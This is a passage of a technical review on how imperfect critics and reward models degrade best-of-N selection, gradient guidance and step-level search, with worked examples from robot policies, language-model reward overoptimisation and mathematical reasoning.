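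Kim and colleagues trained a separate critic for each task on recordings of the model's own attempts, with a reward only at the end of each attempt. They used two of the protections described in earlier sections. First, the training targets used only the chunk that came next in the same recording, never an unseen one. Second, the critic was pessimistic, because its score was the average of its ten networks' scores minus half their standard deviation.

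If the scores had been the exact values of the model's own behaviour, picking the highest-scoring of four chunks at every decision could not have lowered the expected return, so the scores were wrong. If they had varied at random from one decision to the next, the choices would have been random too and success would have stayed near 75 percent, so the critic must have consistently favoured worse chunks.

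The researchers checked their critics on 1,200 episodes from 40 LIBERO tasks. Successful episodes scored higher than failed ones, and their scores rose as the task progressed. But this check compares scores across different situations, and Singh and Aphale's critics also tracked progress across situations while being far less informative within a single situation.

### Rare proposals or accumulated drift

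Kim and colleagues attribute the collapse to over-optimisation. They say that choosing among more samples increasingly favours rare proposals that the critic overrates because its training data barely cover them. They ruled out some simple mistakes, such as loading the wrong critic, reversing the ranking or drawing proposals that weren't independent. But they did not measure how rare the chosen chunks were, either by probability under the model or by distance from the recorded chunks.

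They do point to the rising predicted gain as a sign of over-optimisation. On its own, though, the gain says little, because the highest score in a pool rises with N even for a perfect critic. The way it rises is more informative. Averaged over the four suites, it was 0.200, 0.288 and 0.352. Normally distributed scores that gave 0.200 at N = 4 would give 0.277 and 0.343 at the larger sizes, which is close. If the gain came from overrated proposals that made up 1 percent of the total, it would almost double each time N doubled. The critic's scores therefore seem to have varied widely among ordinary proposals. (The comparison is rough, because the robot visited different states at each N.)

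When the critic picks the highest-scoring of four proposed actions, on average a fifth of the model's proposals in the same state would score even higher, so the chosen action is usually not an extreme case.

Isolated fatal proposals can't fully explain the observed success rate. If the critic made a fatal choice at 13 percent of decisions, a task with 20 decisions would succeed about 6 percent of the time (0.87^20), which is close to the observed rate. But for a pool of four proposals to contain a fatal one 13 percent of the time, about 3.4 percent of all proposals would have to be fatal. The model acting alone would then complete the task only half the time.

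Suppose that every failure comes from a single fatal chunk, and that the critic picks a fatal chunk whenever the pool contains one. If the model alone succeeds with probability p, best-of-four should then succeed with probability at least p^4. For MolmoAct2 that is 0.75^4, or 32 percent, and under the Clean condition 0.972^4, or 89 percent. The observed rates were lower, at 4.3 and 8.2 percent.

The damage must therefore have built up over several decisions. Suppose each proposal would put the gripper too far left or right, with a standard deviation of 1 mm, and nothing corrects the errors. After 20 random choices, the errors partly cancel and the gripper is typically about 4.5 mm off. If the critic always picks the rightmost of four proposals, the gripper ends up about 21 mm to the right, even though no single proposal was rare or would have caused a failure by itself.

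By choosing among four proposals, the critic can make any one of them at most four times as likely. Over 20 decisions, it can make a particular sequence of choices up to 4^20 (about a trillion) times as likely. The robot can therefore reach, through ordinary steps, states that are missing from the critic's data and possibly from the model's demonstrations too. In such a state, the critic's scores are extrapolations and the model's proposals may be poor. So Kim and colleagues may be right that the robot ended up outside the data, even if rare proposals did not take it there.

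Two other explanations fit the results. The critic may have ranked chunks wrongly in familiar states, for instance by giving high scores to chunks that made no progress. A steady bias would be enough to cause this, even if the robot never left the states covered by the training data. Or the critic may have switched between plans. If a robot can grasp a bowl from either side, and the critic scores the left higher at one decision and the right higher at the next, the gripper may hover between them until time runs out. The unguided model also generates each chunk afresh, so it can switch too, but it has no critic to make these uncommon switches more frequent.

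To separate some of these explanations, the researchers could let the critic choose only the first chunk of each episode, when the robot is still in a familiar state, and leave the rest to the model. If success stayed near 75 percent, the harm would have to come from repeated selection. If it fell sharply, that would show that the critic ranked badly from the start.

### The same method on two other models

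Best-of-N selection did little to the other two robot models in the study. The researchers tried N = 4, 8 and 16 and kept the best value for each suite:

| Model | Tasks | Success alone | Best-of-N | N kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | LIBERO Goal | 76.6% | 78.0% | 8 |
| SmolVLA | LIBERO Object | 89.6% | 90.6% | 8 |
| SmolVLA | LIBERO Spatial | 71.6% | 71.2% | 4 |
| SmolVLA | LIBERO-10 | 33.6% | 33.6% | 4 |
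| π0.5 | RoboCasa (18 kitchen tasks) | 44.0% | 45.6% | 4 |

When the best N was chosen separately for each task, the rates rose to 82.4, 92.0, 75.4, 35.4 and 49.6 percent. Much of that increase could be luck, because each task had 50 trials and keeping the best of three equally good settings could add as much as five points by chance.

These results make the collapse harder to explain. The number of decisions can't be the only cause, because SmolVLA also carries out ten movements per decision. π0.5 carries out 50, which gives the critic fewer chances to interfere. A high success rate leaves few failures for a critic to learn from, but that isn't enough to explain the collapse either, because SmolVLA already succeeded in 90 percent of Object trials. Kim and colleagues do not explain why the same recipe failed so badly with only one of the three models.

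### Small corrections from the same critic

All three robot models use flow matching, like the generator in Lin and colleagues' OGBench experiments, and each small step from noise to action follows a learned velocity v. Instead of waiting for finished proposals, a critic can adjust these steps. Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Gradient Guidance of Flow Policies in Reinforcement Learning*, introduced one way to do this, called Q-Guided Flow (QGF). At time t, which runs from 0 to 1, let a_t be the half-formed action. QGF first estimates the finished action â with a single jump, then takes a corrected step of size δ:

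â = a_t + (1 − t) · v(s, a_t, t)

a_{t+δ} = a_t + δ · [v(s, a_t, t) + w · ∇Q(s, â)]

The weight w sets how strongly the critic's gradient, ∇Q, pulls on the action. With w = 0, the model acts alone.

Kim and colleagues' own method, Adjoint Guidance Flow (AGF), calculates how changing a partly generated action would affect the final score after all the remaining steps. Kim and colleagues train a small network to predict this effect, so the robot does not need to run the critic. AGF aims to maximize the final score minus a penalty that grows with the square of each correction, which discourages large departures from the model.

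On LIBERO-Pro, the gradient methods raised MolmoAct2's success rate from 75.0 percent to 76.0–76.2 percent with one weight per suite, and to 77.2–77.5 percent with one weight per task. The researchers attribute this to the methods making local corrections around what the model would have done anyway, where the critic has enough data.

That is plausible, but the corrections also had very little effect of any kind. AGF's average gain was 1.1 points, with a 95 percent interval from 0.4 to 1.9. The researchers chose each weight by its success rate, which would have ruled out harmful settings. For best-of-N, the mildest setting they tried was four candidates. They did not report how far the corrections moved the actions.

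Best-of-N and gradient correction also use different information from the critic. Suppose the critic scores a good plan 0.5 and a bad one 0.7. If the model proposes both, best-of-N picks the bad plan. A gradient correction that starts from the good plan depends only on the slope of the scores nearby, so a weak correction leaves the robot close to the good plan. A critic can therefore rank the plans wrongly and still give harmless corrections.

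The same critic hurt performance more when the researchers used its gradients to fine-tune MolmoAct2 itself, lowering average success to about 56 percent. This method had raised SmolVLA's average from 68 to 73 percent, so the researchers think it needs more than an equal training budget to be stable on a model as large as MolmoAct2.

Critics trained in this way can still be useful. On a physical robot arm running MolmoAct2, AGF raised the success rate from 66.7 to 84.0 percent over 75 paired trials, while QGF reached 68.0 percent. The researchers had trained new critics on recordings from that robot. They did not test best-of-N on the robot.

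### When best-of-N was the stronger method

Zhou and colleagues had found almost the reverse three months earlier. They compared ways of using a critic on 20 simulated manipulation tasks from OGBench, where ranking imitated proposals had also worked in earlier experiments. Best-of-4 did worse than QGF, but best-of-16 matched or slightly beat it. The main drawback was the computation needed to generate every proposal in full.

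The harmful method in this study works like QGF, but it takes the critic's gradient at the half-formed action a_t instead of first jumping to a finished action. The critic had never trained on half-formed actions, which are partly noise. Zhou and colleagues measured the distance from each method's final actions to the nearest recorded ones, which Kim and colleagues did not. Of the gradient methods they compared, this one produced the actions furthest from the data. The critic also gave those actions the highest scores, above even the actions chosen by best-of-N.

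Despite the higher scores, this method succeeded less often than QGF, averaging 44 percent over the 20 tasks compared with 53 percent. Together with the distances, this is good evidence that the critic overrated unfamiliar actions. But performance did not collapse, and the same gradient beat QGF on the easiest task in a separate set of experiments.

A gradient taken at half-formed actions can fail even with a perfect critic, because it ignores how the remaining steps will change the action. Zhou and colleagues showed this in a one-dimensional example, where they gave each method the exact value function and a model with three clusters of actions. QGF reached the best action, but the gradient at half-formed actions did not lead there at any weight they tried. In the robot tasks, the actions this gradient produced did score highly with the critic, so the critic's errors were probably the larger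 problem there.

Zhou and colleagues trained their critics with implicit Q-learning on datasets of 100 million recorded steps of mixed quality, so the critics had seen many good and bad actions. Kim and colleagues trained theirs on one model's attempts at one task. When Zhou and colleagues trained their critic on only half or a quarter of the data, QGF did worse on some tasks. Cutting the imitation model's data by the same amounts made little difference. This fits the idea that the coverage of the critic's training data matters most, but the test used QGF, not best-of-N, and the two studies differ in too many other ways to isolate the cause.

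### A generator that learns online

Neither study let the critic learn from its mistakes during deployment. *OGPO* (Patil, Nakamoto and colleagues, 2026) trained the generator and the critic together while a simulated robot practised. Bad actions the robot tries then enter the training data, so the critic should learn to score them lower.

Off-policy Generative Policy Optimization (OGPO) starts from an imitation model that succeeds at most half the time. For each recorded state, the model generates a group of actions and the critic scores them. Training makes actions that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. The robot doesn't have to carry out these actions, so the model can train on many scores between real attempts.

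The generator still exploited the critic. Success rates oscillated on a task that requires precise tool placement and levelled off on a long two-armed transfer task. Successful attempts quickly became shorter, partly because the reward was −1 for every step until the task was complete, so the oscillations alone don't prove that the critic was wrong. Patil and colleagues also compared the critic's scores with the returns from 32 attempts at each of three stages of training, and found that the scores swung between overestimates and underestimates.

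The problem was worse when the critic saw only images. To find out whether the policy or the critic was responsible, the researchers gave each of them either images or the simulator's exact state. The results on one task were:

| | Critic sees exact state | Critic sees images |
|---|---|---|
| Policy sees exact state | Learned | Collapsed |
| Policy sees images | Learned | Failed to improve |

A policy could evidently learn from images as long as its critic did not have to. The researchers suspect that image-based critics are less accurate, and therefore easier to exploit, because their inputs are much richer. The comparison covers one task and one way of processing images. Kim and colleagues' critics also relied on images, but so did the harmless ones.

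Two changes helped. One was to keep training the generator to imitate actions from successful attempts, which gives it a target that doesn't depend on the critic. The other was to use a score only when several critics all rated the action above its group's average or all rated it below, and then to use the smallest of their estimates. If three critics put an action 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 above average, training uses 0.1. If the third puts it 0.1 below, training skips the action. With image-based critics, imitating successes wasn't enough for stable learning without the agreement rule. Adding best-of-N selection to the trained policy improved results only marginally and could increase the oscillations when the critic was inaccurate.

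### What takes a robot outside the data

Whether a robot's actions stay within the training data depends on how far the method lets the critic shift them and whether anything counteracts that shift. The choice between best-of-N and gradients does not settle this by itself.

Best-of-N chooses among actions the model might have taken anyway, so the robot leaves the training data mainly through a long run of choices biased in the same direction. The critic's gradient can push an action outside the data in a single decision. How far it pushes depends on the gradient's weight and on whether the critic scores finished or partly generated actions. Zhou and colleagues found that too large a weight lowers success even for QGF, which they attribute to actions outside the data.

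If an action is corrected while the imitation model is still generating it, the model's remaining steps can pull it back toward familiar behaviour, but no steps remain to do this once the action is finished. Zhou and colleagues also tested correcting finished actions, with up to five gradient steps, and this averaged 12 percent success compared with QGF's 53 percent. The lack of later steps is a likely reason for the lower success rate, but they did not report how far the corrected actions were from the data.

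A generator in training can move furthest from the demonstrations, because each update starts from where the last one ended. But OGPO's policies completed tasks more often and faster by using actions that the original imitation model did not produce. This worked because the robot tried the new actions and the critic learned from the results. MolmoAct2's critic stayed frozen, so it would still have given the same action chunks the same scores after nearly 2,000 failed trials with best-of-four.

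## Language-model answers chosen by a reward model

A robot makes many decisions in a row, so a critic's small mistakes can add up, as they may have done with MolmoAct2. Researchers usually treat a language model's whole answer as a single decision, where the prompt is the state and the answer is the action. The episode ends with the answer, so the answer's value is its reward, and training needs no bootstrapping. A reward model is a critic that scores these answers. Any harm must come from how it scores them and from choosing the highest-scoring one.

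### Learning from comparisons

Developers show people two answers to the same prompt and record which one they prefer. The reward model is typically a language model with an added output that gives a single number, r̂(x,y), for answer y to prompt x. Training usually relies on the Bradley–Terry model, which turns a difference in scores into a probability:

P(y preferred to y′) = 1 / (1 + exp(r̂(x,y′) − r̂(x,y)))

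If two answers score 2 and 1, the predicted chance that a person prefers the higher-scoring one is 73 percent. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded preferences more probable.

Singh and Aphale's contrastive critics learned to compare different goals for the same action, which left them poor at comparing different actions for the same goal. A reward model doesn't have this mismatch because it trains on comparisons between answers to the same prompt, which is also what best-of-N selection requires.

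### A large model in place of human judges

To find out whether selection really improves answers, researchers need far more human judgements than they can afford. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced human judges with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, held back a tenth for testing, and trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the rest.

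They then optimised answers against the proxies by best-of-N selection and by reinforcement learning, which changes the language model's weights to raise the proxy's score. With both methods, the gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

They plotted the gold score against the KL divergence from the base model, the language model before optimisation. For best-of-N this needs no measurement. Let u be the fraction of the base model's answers that score below a given answer. Selection makes that answer N·u^(N−1) times as likely as before, if there are no ties. Averaging the logarithm of this ratio over the selected answers gives

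KL = log N − (N−1)/N

This is 1.84 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) at N = 16, 5.9 at N = 1,000 and 10.0 at N = 60,000.

With d = √KL, and the base model's gold score set to 0, the fitted curves were:

- best-of-N: gold score = d · (a − b·d)
- reinforcement learning: gold score = d · (a − b·log d)

The coefficients a and b differ between the methods and between proxies. The best-of-N curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to the base model's level at twice that distance, while the reinforcement-learning curve returns to that level at about 2.7 times its peak distance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using values of N up to 1,000, then tested its predictions up to 60,000. The reinforcement-learning formula probably fails close to the base model, where its slope approaches infinity.

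Reinforcement learning used much more KL than best-of-N for the same improvement, so KL can't be used to compare how much the two methods have optimised. Larger proxies had a smaller b, so the gold score declined less. Training on more comparisons also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 did little better than chance. A larger language model gained less from optimisation than a smaller one, and its gold score peaked at almost the same KL.

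### Why the gold score falls

Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, both normally distributed with mean 0. Among answers with a given proxy score, the average gold score is then

proxy score · Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise))

If the variances are equal, answers with a proxy score of 2 have an average gold score of 1. The proxy score is too high, but a higher proxy score still means a better answer on average, so noise of this kind can't explain the decline.

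Gao and colleagues expected the decline to come mainly from answers outside the proxy's training distribution. For example, if longer answers are always better in the training data, a proxy may keep rewarding length after it stops helping. They didn't test this. The decline shows that errors are larger or more harmful among the highest-scoring answers, but those answers aren't necessarily of an unfamiliar kind. The proxies were trained on answers from the same language model, so some of the overrated answers may just have been rare.

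Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, repeated the best-of-N experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and recorded the highest average gold score for any N up to 8,192. This peak rose in line with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, which grows by only 40 percent over this 500-fold range. For the smallest proxy, a plain logarithm fitted almost as well (an R² of 0.990 against 0.992), so the exact form is uncertain. Growth in proportion to the number of comparisons fitted badly, with an R² of 0.571.

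Their theory limits the gain over the base model to

σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pm)})

where σ is the standard deviation of the true rewards, K is the permitted KL divergence, m is the number of comparisons, and p is the chance that a given answer is relevant to a given prompt. Once K reaches about log(pm), moving further from the base model can't raise this limit. The theory treats the rewards of different answers as independent, so a comparison reveals nothing about any answer outside it. Real reward models have to generalise, and in the experiment all the test prompts were new. Aouad and colleagues also enlarged the dataset by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so the smallest one covered just two prompts. Much of the improvement may therefore have come from a wider range of prompts.

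### Coverage, error and N

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, worked out how much an imperfect reward model can cost. They take one prompt and measure the reward model's error on answers y that the base model π_ref produces:

ε² = average of (r̂(y) − r*(y))²

where r* is the true reward. They measure regret against a better policy π*, which could be one that always gives the best answer. The coverage coefficient describes how well the base model's answers cover those of π*:

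Cov(π*) = average of π*(y)/π_ref(y) over answers y from π*

If π* always gives an answer that the base model gives 1 percent of the time, the coefficient is 100. It plays much the same role as the concentrability coefficient in Kumar and colleagues' bound for offline learning.

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average size of the reward model's error on π*'s answers is at most √(Cov(π*) · ε²). With a coefficient of 100 and ε = 0.05, this bound is 0.5. If all its error is concentrated on the one answer π* gives, the reward model can be wrong by 0.5 on that answer and still look accurate on the base model's answers. Huang and colleagues prove that, for coefficients of 16 or more, every selection method has cases in which its regret is at least a quarter of √(Cov(π*) · ε²).

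For best-of-N, they prove that once N is large enough, regret is at most a constant times

R_max · Cov(π*) · log(R_max/ε) / N + √(N · ε²)

where R_max is the highest possible reward. The part divided by N shrinks as sampling becomes more likely to produce a good answer. The other part grows because selection can make any single answer up to N times as likely, including an overrated one.

The best N balances the two and gives a regret roughly proportional to ε^(2/3), whereas the lower limit for all methods is proportional to ε. If ε is 0.001 and everything else is ignored, the regret is 0.01 and the lower limit is 0.001. Huang and colleagues construct cases in which best-of-N has regret this high, so a better proof couldn't remove the gap.

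Best-of-N does better if the ratio π*(y)/π_ref(y) is small for every answer, not only on average. With a well-chosen N, its regret is then proportional to ε, apart from a logarithmic factor. Requiring a small ratio for every answer is a much stronger condition than requiring a small average. If π* gives some answer once in a thousand times and the base model gives it once in a million, the ratio for that answer is 1,000, but the coverage coefficient is only about 2 if the two policies otherwise agree.

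### Four possible answers

Suppose the base model can give four answers to a prompt, and the reward model is wrong only about the rarest:

| Answer | Share of base model's answers | True reward | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague | 60% | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Decent | 29% | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Excellent | 10% | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Bogus | 1% | 0 | 1.0 |

The mean squared error is 0.01 · 1² = 0.01. Best-of-N returns the bogus answer whenever it appears among the candidates, which gives these averages:

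| N | Score of chosen answer | True reward of chosen answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| 4 | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| 11 | 0.76 | 0.66 |
| 64 | 0.89 | 0.42 |
| 256 | 0.98 | 0.06 |

The true reward peaks at N = 11 and then falls, as in the 2022 experiments. A user who sees only the scores can't tell where the peak is. The base model produces the bogus answer, so a strict support constraint wouldn't exclude it.

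### Pessimistic selection

With best-of-N, a larger N makes a good answer more likely to appear but also gives the reward model's errors more influence. Huang and colleagues' alternative controls these separately. It aims to draw each answer y with probability

π_ref(y) · w(y), where w(y) = max{0, (r̂(y) − λ)/β}

The user chooses β, and a larger value makes the rule more cautious. The cutoff λ makes the probabilities sum to 1. The rule works as follows:

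1. Sample N answers from the base model and score them.
2. Find the λ for which the average of w(y) over these answers is 1.
3. Calculate the largest weight any answer could have, (R_max − λ)/β.
4. Sample fresh answers one at a time. Accept each with a probability equal to its weight divided by the largest possible weight, and return the first accepted answer.
5. If N answers pass without an acceptance, return one more sample from the base model.

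If β is 0.04 in the four-answer example, λ is 0.56, given enough samples to estimate it accurately. The weights are 0 for the vague answer, 1 for the decent one, 6 for the excellent one and 11 for the bogus one. The rule therefore returns the decent answer 29 percent of the time, the excellent answer 60 percent and the bogus answer 11 percent. The average true reward is 0.654, and sampling more answers doesn't change it.

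The rule doesn't detect that the bogus answer is bad, and gives it the largest weight. It only limits how much a high score can raise a rare answer's probability. A poor choice of β removes this protection. At 0.002 or below, the rule always returns the bogus answer. The best β, 0.024, gives 0.667, slightly more than best-of-N's best result of 0.660.

In general, with enough samples, the rule's regret is at most a constant times

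√(Cov(π*) · ε²) + β · Cov(π*) + ε²/β

With β = √(ε²/Cov(π*)), the bound becomes proportional to √(Cov(π*) · ε²), which matches the lower limit for all methods up to a constant factor. The bound doesn't get worse as N grows, but performance can still fall if it started out better than the bound. Choosing the ideal β requires knowing the reward model's error and the coverage, and users generally know neither.

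Huang and colleagues tested the rule on school mathematics (GSM8K), harder mathematics (MATH) and the mathematics and chemistry questions of a general knowledge test (MMLU). They used four public reward models. With Phi-3-Mini as the base model, these were the percentage changes in accuracy relative to the base model alone:

| Task | Selection rule | OASST (1.4B) | Gemma (2B) | Llama (3B) | ArmoRM (7B) |
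|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Pessimistic | 0.9 | 5.6 | 12.0 | 12.4 |
| GSM8K | Best-of-N | −5.6 | 4.1 | 12.1 | 13.1 |
| MMLU | Pessimistic | −0.7 | 14.3 | 24.5 | 21.1 |
| MMLU | Best-of-N | −5.6 | 7.6 | 25.4 | 16.2 |
| MATH | Pessimistic | 3.4 | 18.4 | 41.5 | 26.7 |
| MATH | Best-of-N | 3.3 | 15.4 | 41.7 | 21.7 |

The comparison gives the pessimistic rule an advantage, because it uses the best β for each case while best-of-N always uses N = 8,192. Even so, many of the differences are within the margins of error, which are about 1 point on GSM8K, 4 on MATH and 5 to 6 on MMLU. The choice of reward model affected the results much more than the selection rule did.

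The theory partly explains the small gap. On these tasks an answer is either right or wrong, so the best policy can be the base model restricted to right answers. The ratio π*(y)/π_ref(y) is then the same for every right answer, and best-of-N is nearly optimal if N is well chosen.

### Counting wins instead of rewards

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, question whether expected reward is the right measure. (Block is an author of both papers.) For conversation or creative writing, people say which of two answers they prefer, and no one observes a true numerical reward. Sriraman and Block therefore measure success by win rate, the chance that the chosen answer beats a random answer from the base model, counting a tie as half.

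They also replace the squared error with a pairwise error, ε_pw, which is roughly how often the reward model ranks two of the base model's answers in the wrong order. Multiplying every score by ten changes the squared error but not the order, so it doesn't affect which answer best-of-N selects.

Their bound on the loss in win rate for best-of-N is a constant times

N · ε_pw · log(1/ε_pw) + E_M(π*), with M = N / log(1/ε_pw)

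E_M(π*) is the sum, over all answers, of any amount by which π*'s probability exceeds M times the base model's. If π* always gives the excellent answer, which the base model gives 10 percent of the time, E_M is 0.5 at M = 5 and 0 when M is 10 or more. Sriraman and Block prove that, apart from the logarithmic factor, no selection method can guarantee a better result than best-of-N with a well-chosen N.

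This doesn't contradict the earlier proof, because the assumptions and the measure of success are different. In the 2025 paper, best-of-N fails in cases involving rare answers that have a large effect on the average reward but hardly affect the win rate. In the four-answer example, ε_pw is about 0.02 because the reward model ranks the bogus answer incorrectly against all the others. ε_pw would be the same if the bogus answer were dangerous instead of useless, and choosing it would still count as one loss. Win rate suits a comparison of writing styles, but it's a poor measure where a few answers could do serious harm. Sriraman and Block also prove that a small pairwise error gives no general guarantee about expected reward.

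The earlier warning about large N still applies under the new measure. To remove the danger, Sriraman and Block propose sampling N answers and returning one at random from the top N/M (rounded up). Their bound on its loss in win rate is a constant times E_M(π*) + M · ε_pw + 1/N, so increasing N does no harm once M is fixed. In the four-answer example, with M = 10 and a very large N, this rule returns the excellent answer 90 percent of the time and the bogus one 10 percent of the time, for an average true reward of 0.72. With M = 100 it always returns the bogus answer, so users still have to choose M well.

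The paper also gives constructed cases in which the pessimistic rule loses far more in win rate than the top-N/M rule. The pessimistic rule's weights depend on the size of the scores, which a small pairwise error doesn't constrain. The paper contains no experiments, so it doesn't show how often such cases arise in practice.

### What a divergence penalty bounds

The pessimistic rule's distribution maximises the average score minus β times the chi-squared divergence from the base model. For a policy π, this divergence is ½ · (Cov(π) − 1), so penalising it keeps the coverage coefficient Cov(π) small. By the Cauchy–Schwarz argument, this limits the average error of the scores on the policy's answers if ε is small.

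Developers more often penalise KL divergence when they train a language model against a reward model. KL gives much less protection against rare answers. Suppose an answer has a probability of one in a million under the base model, and a new policy gives it 10 percent of the time but otherwise behaves like the base model. The two measures compare this policy with best-of-16 as follows:

| Policy | KL divergence | Chi-squared divergence | Probability of the rare answer |
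|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-16 | 1.84 | 3.6 | At most 0.0016% |
| New policy | 1.06 | About 5,000 | 10% |

The new policy is closer to the base model in KL divergence. If the reward model scores the rare answer 1 too high and every other answer correctly, its ε is only 0.001, but it scores the new policy's answers 0.1 too high on average.

A KL penalty also makes the ideal distribution harder to sample, because that distribution multiplies each answer's probability by a factor proportional to exp(r̂(y)/β). With rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.04, the pessimistic rule's accept-reject sampling could take on the order of e^25, or 72 billion, samples. The chi-squared version needs on the order of 1/β, or 25, ignoring a logarithmic factor.

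In the 2022 experiments, a KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early. At a given KL, policies trained with the penalty had higher proxy scores, but their gold scores were no better. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend heavily on the training settings.

### Likely answers that the reward model has not seen

Both penalties measure distance from the language model that generates the answers, not from the reward model's training data, which may have come from other models or an earlier version of that one.

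Suppose a new language model gives a certain kind of bad answer 30 percent of the time, and the reward model scores that kind of answer highest, though its training data contained none. Best-of-4 sampling then returns a bad answer of this kind 76 percent of the time. A policy that always gives this kind of answer has a KL divergence of only 1.20 nats from the language model, less than that of best-of-16. A KL penalty can't identify these answers as unusual, because the language model already gives them often.

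In the theory, this corresponds to a large ε. Huang and colleagues define ε using the current language model's answers, and note that developers can reduce it by training the reward model on those answers. Even if the reward model has a low error on its own test data, ε can still be large if those data came from a different source.

The experiments described here don't show how large this effect is. Aouad and colleagues used the same language model for the training and test answers, so only the prompts were new. Huang and colleagues paired language models with public reward models that other groups had trained, and the results ranged from a loss to a large gain. But those reward models also differed in size and training method. A direct test would take answers that the generator is equally likely to produce, group them by similarity to the reward model's training data, and compare the reward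 model's accuracy across the groups.

One remedy is to collect new human comparisons as the language model changes and retrain the reward model on them. The comparisons can correct the reward model's errors, as trying an action can correct a robot's critic. Gao and colleagues estimate that, under reinforcement learning, covering the same distance d in k rounds with a new reward model each time would add b · d · log k to the final gold score. They assume that a and b stay the same from round to round, and they didn't test the estimate.

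Where a program can check answers, the reward model doesn't have to choose the final one. *Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify* (Dughmi, Haghifam and Kalayci, 2026) uses it only to decide which answers to check first. The method samples larger and larger pools of answers, checks the highest-scoring ones in each, and stops at the first one that passes. If the reward model overrates a wrong answer, the method wastes a check on it but doesn't output it.

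Dughmi and colleagues compared this method with the lowest-cost fixed plan that always found a correct answer, using only problems for which the language model had produced at least one. Their method also always succeeded, and its average cost was 2.9 times lower on competition mathematics and 5.5 times lower on programming. Their guarantee on cost assumes that a higher-scoring answer is never less likely to be correct. They report that their mathematics and programming data support this assumption, but note that the relationship between score and correctness can change from one prompt or subject to another.

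## Partial solutions ranked during search in mathematics

Reward models usually score finished answers. In mathematics, a critic can also score an unfinished solution, so a program can drop a bad line of reasoning before the language model completes it. The state is the problem and the steps written so far, and the action is the next step. The value of an unfinished solution is the chance that the language model would reach the right answer from there.

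### Training on sampled completions

In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) at OpenAI trained an early critic of this kind. They introduced the GSM8K school mathematics problems and had a language model write 100 solutions to each training problem. A solution counted as correct if its final answer was right, even if the reasoning was flawed. The critic learned to predict this outcome after every token (a word or part of a word). If ten solutions share an opening and three reach the right answer, the squared error is smallest when the critic scores that opening 0.3.

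Another method samples several continuations of an unfinished solution. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes the usual label as the fraction that reach the reference answer. These labels are noisy. With ten continuations, an unfinished solution that leads to the reference answer 5 percent of the time gets a label of 0 about 60 percent of the time.

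Neither method needs bootstrapping, but both measure how likely one particular generator is to succeed. A stronger generator might complete a partial solution that the original could not, so a score that is accurate for the original can be too low for the stronger one.

A process reward model, or step critic, instead predicts whether each step is correct. That is a different quantity, because a step that only restates the problem is correct but doesn't bring the solution any closer.

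Cobbe and colleagues used their critic only to choose among finished solutions. With a generator and critic of 6 billion parameters each, accuracy rose as the critic ranked more solutions per problem, up to about 400, then fell. They suggested that larger pools contain more wrong solutions that the critic scores highly. They didn't test whether those solutions were unlike the training data. Taking a vote among the answers of several top-ranked solutions helped, and the best number to include grew from between 3 and 5 with 100 solutions to about 30 with 3,200.

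### Selecting at every step

Step-level beam search uses the critic to score solutions while they are still being written. It samples K candidate steps, keeps the b highest-scored partial solutions, and samples K/b next steps from each of those. This repeats until b solutions are complete. Beam search never returns to a partial solution it has discarded, whereas some tree searches can go back to a branch they had left.

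Suppose a problem takes two steps, and the generator can open in three ways:

| Opening | Share of openings | Chance of finishing correctly | Critic's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 50% | 40% | 0.4 |
| Muddled | 40% | 0% | 0 |
| Tempting shortcut | 10% | 0% | 0.9 |

The critic misjudges only the shortcut and scores every finished solution correctly. A search that keeps one branch samples eight openings, and 43 percent of the time none of them is the shortcut. In that case, the search almost always keeps a sound opening and then samples eight second steps, with a 98 percent chance that at least one is right. The search therefore succeeds 42 percent of the time overall, compared with 20 percent for a single ordinary sample.

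The next table shows the chance that at least one finished solution is correct, with eight candidates per branch:

| Finished solutions | Repeated sampling | Search |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 42% |
| 4 | 59% | 60% |
| 8 | 83% | 69% |
| 16 | 97% | 79% |

The search samples 64 openings and keeps eight to finish as solutions. In 31 percent of cases, at least eight of the 64 are shortcuts, and these fill all eight places. If shortcuts made up more than an eighth of all openings, a large enough search would almost always fail.

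The same critic would do no harm if it chose only among finished solutions. Best-of-8 selection would find a correct solution whenever at least one of the eight was correct, which is 83 percent of the time. Search fails more often because it also depends on how the critic scores the opening of a solution.

As with a robot's decisions, the risk adds up over a longer solution. If each selection has a 5 percent risk of losing every promising branch, the risk over ten selections is about 40 percent.

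### Where guided search falls behind

In *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, Yu, Li and Wang (2025) found much the same crossover in practice. Their generators were Mistral 7B and DeepSeekMath 7B, and the test problems came from GSM8K and MATH, which has five levels of difficulty. They trained value critics on 50 sampled solutions per GSM8K problem and 100 per MATH problem, and step critics on Math-Shepherd, a public dataset.

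Coverage is the share of problems for which at least one finished solution was correct. On MATH, the value critic's search started with higher coverage than repeated sampling but fell behind at four finished solutions, and at 32 it trailed by about 20 percentage points. On GSM8K, the step critic's search led by over 20 points with one solution, but it was behind at 16 solutions and trailed by about 5 points at 32.

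The comparison favoured search in that search sampled eight candidate steps for each branch it kept, and so generated roughly eight times as much text as repeated sampling for the same number of finished solutions.

Yu and colleagues also kept the number of finished solutions at eight and raised only the number of candidates. Coverage did not improve and sometimes fell. A perfect critic would not lose coverage this way, so these results suggest that the critic selected poorly.

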